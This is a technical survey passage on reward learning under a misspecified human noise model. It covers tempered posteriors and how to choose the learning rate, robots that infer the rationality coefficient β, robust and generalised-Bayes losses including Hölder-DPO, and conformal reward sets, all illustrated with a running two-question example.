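Tempering divides the whole posterior covariance matrix by w, so it can match the sandwich covariance only if J is a multiple of H. This is always true with one parameter, where the right value is w = H/J, but it is usually false with several, so any choice of w is then a compromise.

Lyddon and colleagues use

w = tr(H J⁻¹ H) / tr(H)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a family of alternatives by minimising the mismatch between the slopes of the two log-densities. The simplest is tr(H)/tr(J). Onizuka proves that it is never larger than Lyddon and colleagues' value, so it gives a posterior at least as wide. All these rules agree when there is one parameter.

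In the version of the two-question example with equally many trade-off questions, matching the actual spread of the estimates requires w = 1.46 for the weight of feature 1 and w = 0.86 for the weight of feature 2, so any single w is a compromise.

| Choice of w | Value | Coverage for feature 1 | Coverage for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 98% | 93% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.35 | 96% | 88% |
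| Onizuka's simplest rule | 1.18 | 97% | 91% |
| Exact match for feature 2 | 0.86 | 99% | 95% |

Coverage here refers to the KL-closest weights, (1.49, 1.88). Both formulas give a w above 1, so they narrow the posterior and reduce feature 2's coverage, which was already too low.

A matrix can correct each direction separately. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, extend an earlier correction by Shaby called the open-faced sandwich. They sample from a tempered posterior with any convenient w and then transform every draw:

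calibrated draw = estimate + S^(1/2) P^(−1/2) (draw − posterior mean)

P is the covariance of the draws, and S is the sandwich covariance estimated from the data. Multiplying by P^(−1/2) removes the posterior's spread, including any effect of w, and multiplying by S^(1/2) replaces it with the correct spread. Tamano and Tomo prove that with enough data the result has the right width for any w within a fixed range.

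Their simulation used 200 datasets, each with 100 groups of five related observations, and 20 values of w from 0.01 to 100. Coverage of the uncalibrated 95% intervals fell from 100% at the smallest w to 10.5% at the largest, while coverage of the calibrated intervals stayed between 96.5% and 97.0%. The method estimates the sandwich covariance from whole groups, so it could also handle preference datasets in which annotators give repeated labels.

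The coefficient that generated the data in this simulation was 2, but the intervals covered a target of about 0.816. This target includes the effect of a penalty in the regression, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The calibrated intervals were about 0.19 wide, so an interval centred on the target would end far short of 2. Tamano and Tomo state that they measure coverage of the penalised target.

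In the version with trade-off questions, the correction would give both weights the right standard deviations but would not move the centre of the posterior. The true weight of feature 1 would then lie about 9 standard deviations from the estimate instead of 7, so a more accurate width can make the learner more confident that the true reward is wrong.

### Choosing w by checking predictions

Checking how well the tempered posterior predicts the data seems a natural way to choose w. Zafar and Nicholls proposed such a rule in 2024, using a posterior predictive check. The analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and calculates how often the simulated data have a lower log-likelihood than the real data. A very small probability suggests a poor fit, and the rule picks the smallest w that passes the check.

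*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proves that this check cannot identify w in linear regression with normal noise and standard uninformative priors. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, tempering doesn't change the estimate, and the simulated errors have the same distribution whatever coefficients are drawn from the posterior. The check therefore gives the same result for every w. If the variance is unknown, the result depends only on w, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, so the rule chooses the same w whatever values are observed.

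The rule usually selects the smallest w available. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, it selected 0.1, and its 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of new observations. These intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from ordinary Bayes or from a w chosen on held-out data. The proof doesn't cover informative priors or other kinds of data, and Le does not dispute the good results that Zafar and Nicholls reported for a complex model of how word meanings change.

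Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use held-out data to choose w. To estimate parameters, they score the probability that the tempered posterior gives to the whole held-out set at once. As that set grows, the w with the best score becomes the one that puts the most posterior density on the KL-closest parameter. To predict, they score each held-out observation separately, but they note a result by McLatchie and colleagues that such predictions hardly depend on w when the training set is large.

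In the two-question example with a flat prior, the predicted probability of a single answer does not depend on w. If the person has picked the better option in 95.3% of feature-1 questions, the tempered posterior for the choice rate is a beta distribution whose mean is 95.3% at every w. Scoring held-out answers one at a time therefore gives no information about w. Scoring them jointly does, but the joint score is higher for values of w that put more posterior density on (3, 1), because the held-out answers come from the same unevenly careful person.

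### Tempering a learner that chooses its own data

These experiments temper posteriors for regressions and other statistical models, but none infers a reward from a person's choices. Judging how far the results carry over requires examining the choice model itself. In reward learning, Horter and colleagues use a closely related method that gives less weight to answers flagged as biased, but it relies on outside information about each comparison, which tempering with a single w does not use.

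Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study a related problem in which a learner looks for the maximum of an unknown function by choosing where to take noisy measurements. If the learner becomes confident too early, it keeps measuring near the best point so far and misses better ones elsewhere. In their model, tempering with weight w has the same effect as replacing the assumed noise variance σ² with σ²/w.

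In an illustrative run, the learner with w = 0.1 had found the region of the highest peak by the tenth round, with a best measurement of 0.968. Learners with w = 0.5 and w = 1 were still at about 0.82. One run is weak evidence, but Li and Luo also prove bounds on the total loss. Tempering reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but because of another part, a smaller w is not always better. They propose lowering w whenever prediction errors exceed what the model expects. This rule would never lower w for the two-question learner, because its predictions are accurate.

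A tempered reward learner could benefit in a similar way if it chooses its own questions. After 1,000 questions about each feature, an ordinary learner is practically certain that feature 1 matters more, so it expects little benefit from asking the person to trade one feature against the other. A learner with w = 0.01 still assigns a probability of about 11% to the opposite ranking, so it has a reason to ask. The answers would conflict with its beliefs almost immediately. But it would need about 480 of them to correct the ranking, as many as an ordinary learner, because w reduces the influence of new and old answers equally.

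## Robots that estimate how well their human model fits

A robot can also treat β as unknown and keep estimating it while it works. High values of β become more probable when a person acts as the model predicts, and low values become more probable when the person doesn't, which makes the robot rely less on the model. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this idea for robots that move around people. They call β "model confidence", because a person who looks irrational may be avoiding an obstacle that the robot doesn't know about.

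### Updating β at every step

In their main example, a small quadcopter crosses a room where someone is walking. The robot models the walker as Boltzmann-rational, with a reward that favours the shortest route to a goal. It considers about ten values of β, spaced on a log scale, and updates their probabilities after every step:

new P(β) ∝ old P(β) × P(observed step | β)

Between updates it evens out the probabilities slightly, so that older steps gradually count for less.

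Suppose the walker can go straight ahead, turn left or turn right, and a turn reduces the reward by 1. The model gives the step straight ahead a probability of 99.99% at β = 10 and 34% at β = 0.05. If these two values of β start equally probable, a single turn raises the probability of the lower value to 99.99%. Without the evening-out, the walker would then have to take nine steps straight ahead to bring that probability back below 50%.

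The robot uses these probabilities to predict where the walker might be at each moment. A low β spreads the prediction over more of the room. The robot rejects any point on its planned path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, after allowing for how far the quadcopter might drift. The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Ten independent moments at 1% each would give a total risk of almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to catch growing risks.

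### Tests with recorded walkers

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter flying through the same space. They compared the inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

| Walk | Distance kept from the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Round a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about | Larger with inferred β | Shorter with inferred β |
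| To two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

At the coffee spill, even the robot with β = 0.05, which should have been the most cautious, came closer to the walkers. This may be because a very broad prediction puts less than 1% of the probability on any one spot, so the planner treats that spot as safe.

The two fixed values of β are extremes, and a moderate one might have done nearly as well as the inferred β. The walkers were also recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

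*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a wheeled robot among up to five people. The robot infers β and each person's goal together. It runs thousands of simulated paths in parallel on a graphics processor, so it can update its prediction for one person about 125 times a second.

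At first the robot was too cautious around groups, because the predicted positions of several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by assuming that anyone the camera saw standing still would not move fast. They also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. A low β widens the predictions, but they still come from the same model of how people move.

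### What a low β does to evidence about the reward

When the reward is unknown, β also determines how much each action reveals about it. Take two candidate rewards, and let D(x) be the difference between the values they give to option x. For small β, the log-likelihood ratio between them after the person chooses x is approximately:

β × (D(x) − average of D over all the options)

At β = 0 the ratio is zero and the posterior over rewards stays at the prior. An action that no reward explains well shifts probability towards low values of β, so it has little effect on the inferred reward.

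Tempering also shrinks the log-likelihood ratio, but the robot can't use Bayes' rule to infer the power w from the same choices. Choice probabilities are at most 1, so raising them to a smaller power never makes them smaller, and w = 0 would fit any data best. Lowering β, by contrast, makes poor choices more probable and good choices less probable, so the data can favour either a high or a low value.

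### Learning from a push

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a robot arm that learns from people pushing it. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup, and the only feature in its reward model is the cup's height above the table. A person pushes the arm away from their body, which also lowers the cup a little. An ordinary learner infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

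Inferring β and the reward weights together was too slow for a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β first. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about. It then finds the weakest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on those features. If the real push is u and has k components, the estimate is:

β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The denominator measures wasted effort. In a simplified case with two directions, a person pushes 1 unit down and 3 units sideways. A push of 1 unit straight down would have changed the height just as much, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)) ≈ 0.11. If the person pushes 3 units down and 1 unit sideways instead, β̂ is 1.

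The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the person meant to correct a feature it knows. For this it uses the values of β̂ from earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. The update is then:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in features)

The weights here are costs, α is the step size, and p is roughly the probability that the push was relevant. The standard method sets p to 1. Bobu and colleagues approximate the log-likelihood as linear in the weights, which makes multiplying β by a given p equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power p. The robot chooses a separate p for each push, unlike in the tempered posteriors of the previous section.

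In a first test, 12 people each pushed the arm to correct one feature. Bobu and colleagues afterwards varied which features the robot's model included. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot that treated every push as reliable would have drawn false conclusions.

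Twelve people then took part in a live study with four tasks, two of which required correcting a feature that the robot's model lacked. The main measure was regret, the gap between the features of the robot's trajectory and those of the ideal one.

| Comparison of estimated β with the standard method | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, feature unknown to the robot | Lower | 0.001 |
| Regret, feature known to the robot | No clear difference | 0.9991 |
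| Participants' ratings of unintended learning | Better | 0.0046 |
| Participants' ratings of task completion | No clear difference | 0.35 |

The robot avoided learning the wrong reward, but it still couldn't learn the correct one because it lacked the feature the person cared about. The study also had only 12 participants, so finding no clear difference on known features is weak evidence that the method has no downside when the robot already has the relevant features.

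### Learning from whole demonstrations

A robot learning from demonstrations has time for slower computation. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β and the reward weights jointly. It fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 to separate β from the scale of the reward. The robot compares 19 weight vectors, each at nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

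Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup past a laptop to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

| Participants' aim | Known feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
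| The same, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high β from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | The right weights only after all 12 demonstrations |

The failure in the third row came from a correlation between features. Some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, so the robot could explain them well with the wrong reward. Other participants passed close to the laptop. With all 12 demonstrations combined, β was lower than in the first case, but the robot still leaned towards the laptop explanation.

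In the fourth row, the robot knew the right feature but expected people to lower the cup to the table immediately. Most lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They say perhaps the biggest limitation of their work is misspecification that the robot can explain away.

### High confidence in the wrong weights

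The two-question example is an extreme case of this limitation, because a wrong reward fits the person's answers exactly. With the length of the weight vector fixed at 1 and plentiful data, a robot that infers a single β converges to the following:

| Person and questions | Inferred β | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-question person, original questions | 3.16 | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Same person, equally many trade-off questions added | 2.40 | (0.62, 0.78) |
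| Person with weights (1, 2) who always answers with β = 1 | 2.24 | (0.45, 0.89) |

The robot is most confident in the first row, where it ranks the features wrongly. Its confidence is also high in the second row, although the model's predictions are off by 13.6 percentage points on every kind of question. A fitted β mostly reflects how decisive the person's choices are under the model, and the model can still fit decisive choices badly. To detect the misfit, the robot would have to compare predicted and actual choice rates for each kind of question.

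### A separate β for each feature

The separate coefficients for each feature in *Robots That Know What to Ask* match the way the two-question person behaves. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to:

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each β appears only in a product with its own weight, so the robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether the person neglected a feature or the feature matters little. Fixing the length of the weight vector no longer helps, because the separate β values can change the ratios between weights.

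The robot therefore has to work out which features the person neglected before it asks for further demonstrations. It measures how much each feature varies across the initial demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to that feature. High variation suggests neglect. The robot then names the neglected feature in its request. It uses a high and a low value of β, both tuned on simulated feedback rather than estimated from the person's behaviour.

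In simulations with a robot arm, the demonstrator neglected one or two of the four relevant features in ten initial demonstrations. Up to five targeted demonstrations then improved the inferred reward more than demonstrations about randomly chosen features, though the size of the advantage depended on which features the demonstrator had neglected.

Twelve people also taught a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the normalised reward by 0.021, about 2% of the full range of rewards in the test set. The other two approaches lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

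Most of this advantage came from the separate coefficients. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, much like the others. With the coefficients applied to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation is still useful, because without it the robot has no good reason to assume the person attended to a particular feature. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the detection step wasn't tested with real people.

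### Could this solve the two-question example?

It could, if the person's attention changes in the way the robot assumes. The answers about feature 2 have a variance of 0.197, against 0.045 for feature 1, so a similar test would flag feature 2. Suppose the robot discards the original answers about feature 2 and asks the person to concentrate on it. If the person now answers those questions with β = 3, and the robot assigns β = 3 to both features, it infers the true weights of (1, 2). Any other shared value of β would only rescale the weights.

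But if concentrating raises the person's β for feature 2 only to 1, the robot infers a weight of 2/3 and still prefers feature 1. The robot ranks the features correctly only if that β rises above 1.5. The method can also introduce an error. A person who really has weights of (3, 1) and β = 1 gives the same original answers. If the request triples this person's β for feature 2, the robot infers equal weights for the two features.

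*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with pairwise comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts again with a flat prior on neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the comparisons it expects to learn the most from. In simulation, this recovered an average of 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions, and 30.8% more in the best case.

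If the two-question learner replaced its conclusions about feature 2 with a flat prior after 1,000 questions of each original kind, it would get the ranking right about 97% of the time after 15 trade-off questions, instead of needing about 480. Its weights would approach (3, 4), a ratio of 1.33 instead of 2, because the weight of feature 1 would still be too large.

Merker and colleagues also tested explanations that tell the person which features to focus on. The robot then sets β to zero for all other features, so it can't learn from the answers how to balance a neglected feature against the rest. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose quickly and then declined.

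In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, the new prior and the explanations each improved the inferred reward (p < 0.001 for both). The robot had the correct list of neglected features throughout the study. In simulation, when it mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good information and started from a worse estimate, which it had to correct using the person's answers.

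## Generalised posteriors built on a different loss

Tempering and a fitted β both keep the log-likelihood as the measure of how well a reward fits a person's choices. A generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior, allows any other loss in its place:

generalised posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is the tempered posterior, and w = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Other losses can change which reward fits best, so they can move the posterior's centre as well as change its width.

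### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, justify this formula by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision. They give every candidate distribution ν over the parameters a score, and the best candidate has the lowest score:

score(ν) = average loss under ν + KL divergence from ν to the prior

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Both are averages over ν, so they combine into one:

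score(ν) = Σ ν(θ) × ln(ν(θ) / (prior(θ) × exp(−loss(θ))))

Let Z be the sum of prior × exp(−loss) over all θ. Dividing that product by Z gives a probability distribution, and the score equals the KL divergence from ν to this distribution, minus ln Z. Since Z doesn't depend on ν, the score is lowest when ν equals this distribution.

In the robot-and-rug example with β = 1, the log loss on one detour is 0.31 if the owner is careful and 1.31 if the owner is indifferent. Keeping the 50% prior scores 0.81, and complete certainty in "careful" scores 1.01. The Bayesian posterior, which gives "careful" a probability of 73%, has the lowest possible score, 0.69.

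The loss in this derivation does not have to come from a probability model. To learn about a median, for example, an analyst can use the absolute distance between θ and each observation as the loss.

The KL penalty follows from a coherence requirement that updating on one choice and then another must give the same result as updating on both at once. The exponential form meets this requirement because exp(−loss₁) × exp(−loss₂) = exp(−(loss₁ + loss₂)). If the robot instead penalised distance from the prior by the chi-squared divergence, two detours would raise the probability of "careful" to 74.2% when processed one at a time, but to 75% when processed together. Bissiri and colleagues prove that within a broad class of divergences, only KL avoids this inconsistency.

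This argument fixes how to measure distance from the prior but leaves open how to measure fit to the data. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) replaces the KL divergence between data and model with other divergences. With plentiful data, the posterior then concentrates on the parameters with the lowest expected loss, which may differ from those that minimise the KL divergence.

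### A choice the model thought nearly impossible

Log loss has no upper limit, so a single outlier can change the conclusions, as Jewson points out. The density power divergence limits this effect. Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, apply it to logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. If the model gives the two options probabilities q and 1 − q, and p is the one for the option the person chose, the loss is:

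loss = q^(1+κ) + (1 − q)^(1+κ) − (1 + 1/κ) × p^κ

The tuning parameter κ is positive, and as it approaches zero the loss becomes log loss plus a constant. The table uses κ = 0.5 and adds 2 to the loss, so that a correct prediction made with certainty has zero loss. The "pull" is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly one choice pushes the inferred reward difference.

| Predicted probability of the actual choice | Log loss | Density power loss | Pull under log loss | Pull under density power loss |
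|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 2.69 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Suppose one candidate reward gives the person's choice a probability of 50% and another gives it one in a million. Observing that choice multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by 500,000 under log loss, but by only about 11 under the density power loss with w = 1.

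The pull also falls back towards zero for very surprising choices, a property statisticians call redescending. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (2022) proves the same property for answers on an ordered scale, such as ratings.

Replacing the log loss can bring the posterior closer to the truth. Suppose a person values one unit of a feature at 1 and answers with β = 1, but a recording error flips 5% of the answers. Half the questions offer a difference of 1 unit and half a difference of 10 units. The recorded answers favour the better option in 70.8% of the 1-unit questions and 95.0% of the 10-unit questions. A learner that assumes β = 1 and uses log loss infers a weight of 0.33, because the true weight would make a wrong answer to a 10-unit question extremely unlikely under its noise model. With the density power loss at κ = 0.5, the learner infers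 0.82. A noise model that included the 5% error rate would recover the true value of 1, so the robust loss is most useful when the designer doesn't know what kind of error to expect.

### Why the two-question learner still reaches (3, 1)

For a comparison, the pull under the density power loss equals the pull under log loss multiplied by a weight:

W = (1 + κ) × (q^κ·(1 − q) + q·(1 − q)^κ)

This weight is the same whichever option the person chooses. If the person picks the first option at rate r, the average pull is W × (r − q), which is zero when the predicted rate q equals r. In the two-question example, where the person judges feature 1 more reliably than feature 2, reward weights of (3, 1) make every predicted rate correct. The posterior therefore still converges to (3, 1) instead of the true (1, 2).

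The same is true of any loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted and real probabilities agree. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) confirms that the density power estimator has this property, known as Fisher consistency. It is usually an advantage because it guarantees the right answer when the model is right, but here the model of human noise is wrong, so matching the real probabilities guarantees the wrong reward.

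With equally many trade-off questions, no reward fits perfectly, so the choice of loss affects the limit. At κ = 0.5, the limit moves from (1.49, 1.88) to about (1.56, 2.12). The ratio of the weights improves from 1.26 to 1.36, still far from the true ratio of 2, but the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.32. The density power loss protects against occasional wild answers, whereas this person's answers depart from the model on two of the three kinds of question.

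### The scale of the loss and the cost in data

As with tempering, multiplying the loss by a constant w changes the posterior's width but not its centre. A likelihood has a natural scale because probabilities sum to 1. Other losses have no natural scale, so the designer has to calibrate w even when the model is correct.

In the two-question example, the density power loss with κ = 0.5 and w = 1 makes the posterior variance 2.6 times too large for the weight of feature 1 but only 1.1 times too large for the weight of feature 2, so no single w corrects both. After 1,000 questions of each kind, the false gap between the weights is still 8 standard deviations from zero, compared with 12 under ordinary Bayes.

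A robust loss also wastes some information when the model is right. In simulated logistic regressions with 50 observations, Ghosh and Basu found that the density power estimator was 83–93% as efficient as maximum likelihood at κ = 0.1, and 39–71% as efficient at κ = 0.5. At 39% efficiency, the learner needs about 2.6 times as many answers for the same precision. Extra answers are expensive to collect from people, and the errors that the robust loss protects against may not be present.

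### Does the result still represent a belief?

Bissiri and colleagues regard their update as a valid way to revise beliefs about the parameter that minimises expected loss. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) disagree, proving that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian belief only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that doesn't depend on the parameters. Otherwise they call it a decision posterior, meaning a randomised rule for choosing parameters that balances fit against closeness to a default.

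A loss passes their test if exp(−w × loss), summed over all possible observations, gives the same total for every parameter value. For a comparison under log loss with w = 1, the total is q + (1 − q) = 1. Under the density power loss in the table, the total is 1.11 when the model predicts 50% and 1.07 when it predicts 99%, so this loss fails.

Ramachandran and Amir argue for acting on the posterior's mean reward, but they assume that the posterior represents beliefs about the reward. A robot with a decision posterior needs a separate reason to treat a 90% weight on one reward as a 90% chance that this reward is right.

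A generalised posterior also leaves the designer to justify the loss. Bissiri and colleagues can define a median as the value that minimises a certain loss, so that loss is right by definition. A person's reward isn't defined this way, so whether it minimises a given loss depends on how the person makes choices, which is what the noise model described incorrectly.

### Choosing questions with a generalised posterior

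Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use generalised posteriors to decide which data to collect. The usual method chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain. They compute that gain from the generalised posterior and weight each possible outcome by its exponentiated loss instead of its predicted probability. Outcomes that look like contamination then have less influence on both the choice of experiment and the inference.

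In their illustration, a learner tries to locate two hidden objects by measuring signal strength at points it chooses. When some measurements were corrupted, the ordinary method explored poorly and found neither object, while the generalised method found both. Across their experiments, the generalised method roughly matched the ordinary one when the model was right and tended to beat it when the model was wrong.

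The output is a posterior distribution over parameters, which could be reward weights. But the loss that Barlas and colleagues mainly use depends on how the predicted density changes as the measurement changes slightly. A choice between two options can't change slightly, so a reward learner would need a different loss. Few methods exist for setting w before there are any data. A new loss would also give the two-question learner little reason to ask trade-off questions, because its generalised posterior also narrows around (3, 1).

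### Training language models on flipped labels

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply the density power divergence to DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. They prove that DPO and four of its variants are not redescending, so even an extremely implausible label still influences the model. Their method, Hölder-DPO, is redescending.

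They tested it by flipping 40% of the training labels in a set of multilingual conversations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose the trained model's response over the reference response in 63.1% of cases, compared with 58.0% for ordinary DPO. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7% and 60.2%.

The method can also find suspect labels, because they have a low probability under the trained model. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, 93% of the labels it flagged were flipped, although it estimated the flipped share at only 24%. On Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it estimated that about 25% of labels were bad. Removing the flagged labels improved every training method, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data. A flagged label may be a mistake, or it may come from an annotator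 who sincerely disagrees with the majority.

The theory assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is plausible for lopsided comparisons but not for close ones. If annotators prefer a response 73% of the time, a flipped label often has a probability of 27%.

Hölder-DPO poses a further problem for inferring a reward. It approximates the density power loss, and at the default κ = 2 a label with predicted probability p contributes 2p³ − 3p². If annotators really split 70 to 30, the average loss keeps falling until the model gives the majority response a probability of 100%. Unless training stops first, the model learns which response the majority prefers but not by how much. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is coarse.

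*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead trains against the worst case within a limited chi-squared divergence of the recorded preference rates. With a limit of 0.01 and plentiful data, the two-question learner would infer about (2.6, 0.8) rather than (3, 1). Both estimates are more conservative, but the order of the features is still reversed.

Im and Li (2025) show in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that ordinary losses can work despite flipped labels. If the preferred and rejected examples are well separated and there are enough of them, the model ranks new pairs almost perfectly even when the share of flipped labels is fairly close to half. Random flips at a uniform rate move each preference rate towards 50% but never past it, so the majority preference doesn't change. The guarantee covers only the order of each pair, not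 the size of the reward difference.

The first two of these three papers on preference training each produce a single trained model, and Im and Li derive a bound on ranking errors, so none of the three produces a reward posterior. A designer could obtain one by putting the exact density power loss into the generalised posterior formula, but would then have to calibrate the loss's scale.

### Sets of rewards from held-out answers

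Conformal prediction instead achieves coverage by using held-out data to build sets of plausible outcomes, so it doesn't need a trustworthy posterior. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends it from people's observable answers to unobservable rewards.

The method first trains a pilot model on some of the comparisons. On a separate calibration set, it scores each answer by how unlikely it is under the pilot model. It then sets a threshold so that, for a new question, the answers scoring below it include the person's real answer with probability at least 1 − γ. This guarantee holds even if the pilot model is poor, as long as the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

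The method converts answers to rewards by keeping every reward difference under which the Bradley–Terry model would produce an answer in the set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. The accepted rate of misses for rewards, α, is larger than γ. If the set contains only the first option, the reward difference in its favour must be at least ln((α − γ)/γ). If it contains both options, every reward difference remains possible.

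The guarantee takes two steps to derive. The real answer falls outside the set with probability at most γ. If the Bradley–Terry probabilities under the true reward differ from the real ones by Δ on average (in total variation), the model's probability of falling outside is at most γ + Δ on average. The true reward is missed only when that probability exceeds γ/α, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most:

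(γ + Δ) / (γ/α) = α × (1 + Δ/γ)

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage falls quickly as the model gets worse:

| Average model error Δ | Guaranteed coverage of the true reward difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.20 | None |

A larger γ makes the guarantee more robust but the sets less informative. At γ = 0.15, coverage is still at least 73% when Δ is 0.05, but a set containing only the first option allows any reward difference above −1.1, so either option could be better.

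So the coverage of rewards still needs a noise model, even though the coverage of answers does not. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model, or the Plackett–Luce model for full rankings, correctly links rewards to answers. (Plackett–Luce builds a ranking by repeated Boltzmann choices from the remaining options.) It also assumes that answers are independent given the questions and rewards, which repeated labels from one annotator may violate.

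In the two-question example, Δ is 0.19, so with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05 the guaranteed coverage is only about 6%. The pilot learns (3, 1) and correctly predicts that the person will rarely choose the worse option in a feature-1 question. The answer set for those questions therefore contains only the better option, and this rules out any reward difference below ln 3, or about 1.10. The true difference is 1, so the set excludes the true reward. The answer set for feature-2 questions contains both options, so it excludes no reward. Coverage is therefore 50% instead of 80%, and it comes entirely from these uninformative sets.

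LatentCP-DPO then trains a language model for the worst case within these sets. With a model flexible enough to fit both kinds of question, the best predicted rate is 75% for feature 1 and 50% for feature 2. These rates correspond to weights of about (1.10, 0), so the learner still prefers feature 1 and now gives feature 2 no value. More unlabelled questions would not help, and Liu and colleagues prove that the bias from the sets can persist however many the method uses.

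They also tested the method on Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, using six responses per prompt. At the same target coverage, the method's sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average than those from ordinary DPO, and its accuracy on pairs was almost identical, at 66.6% against 66.5%. The researchers could check the sets of rankings against the data, but nobody knows the true rewards behind Nectar, so they couldn't measure how often the reward sets contain them.
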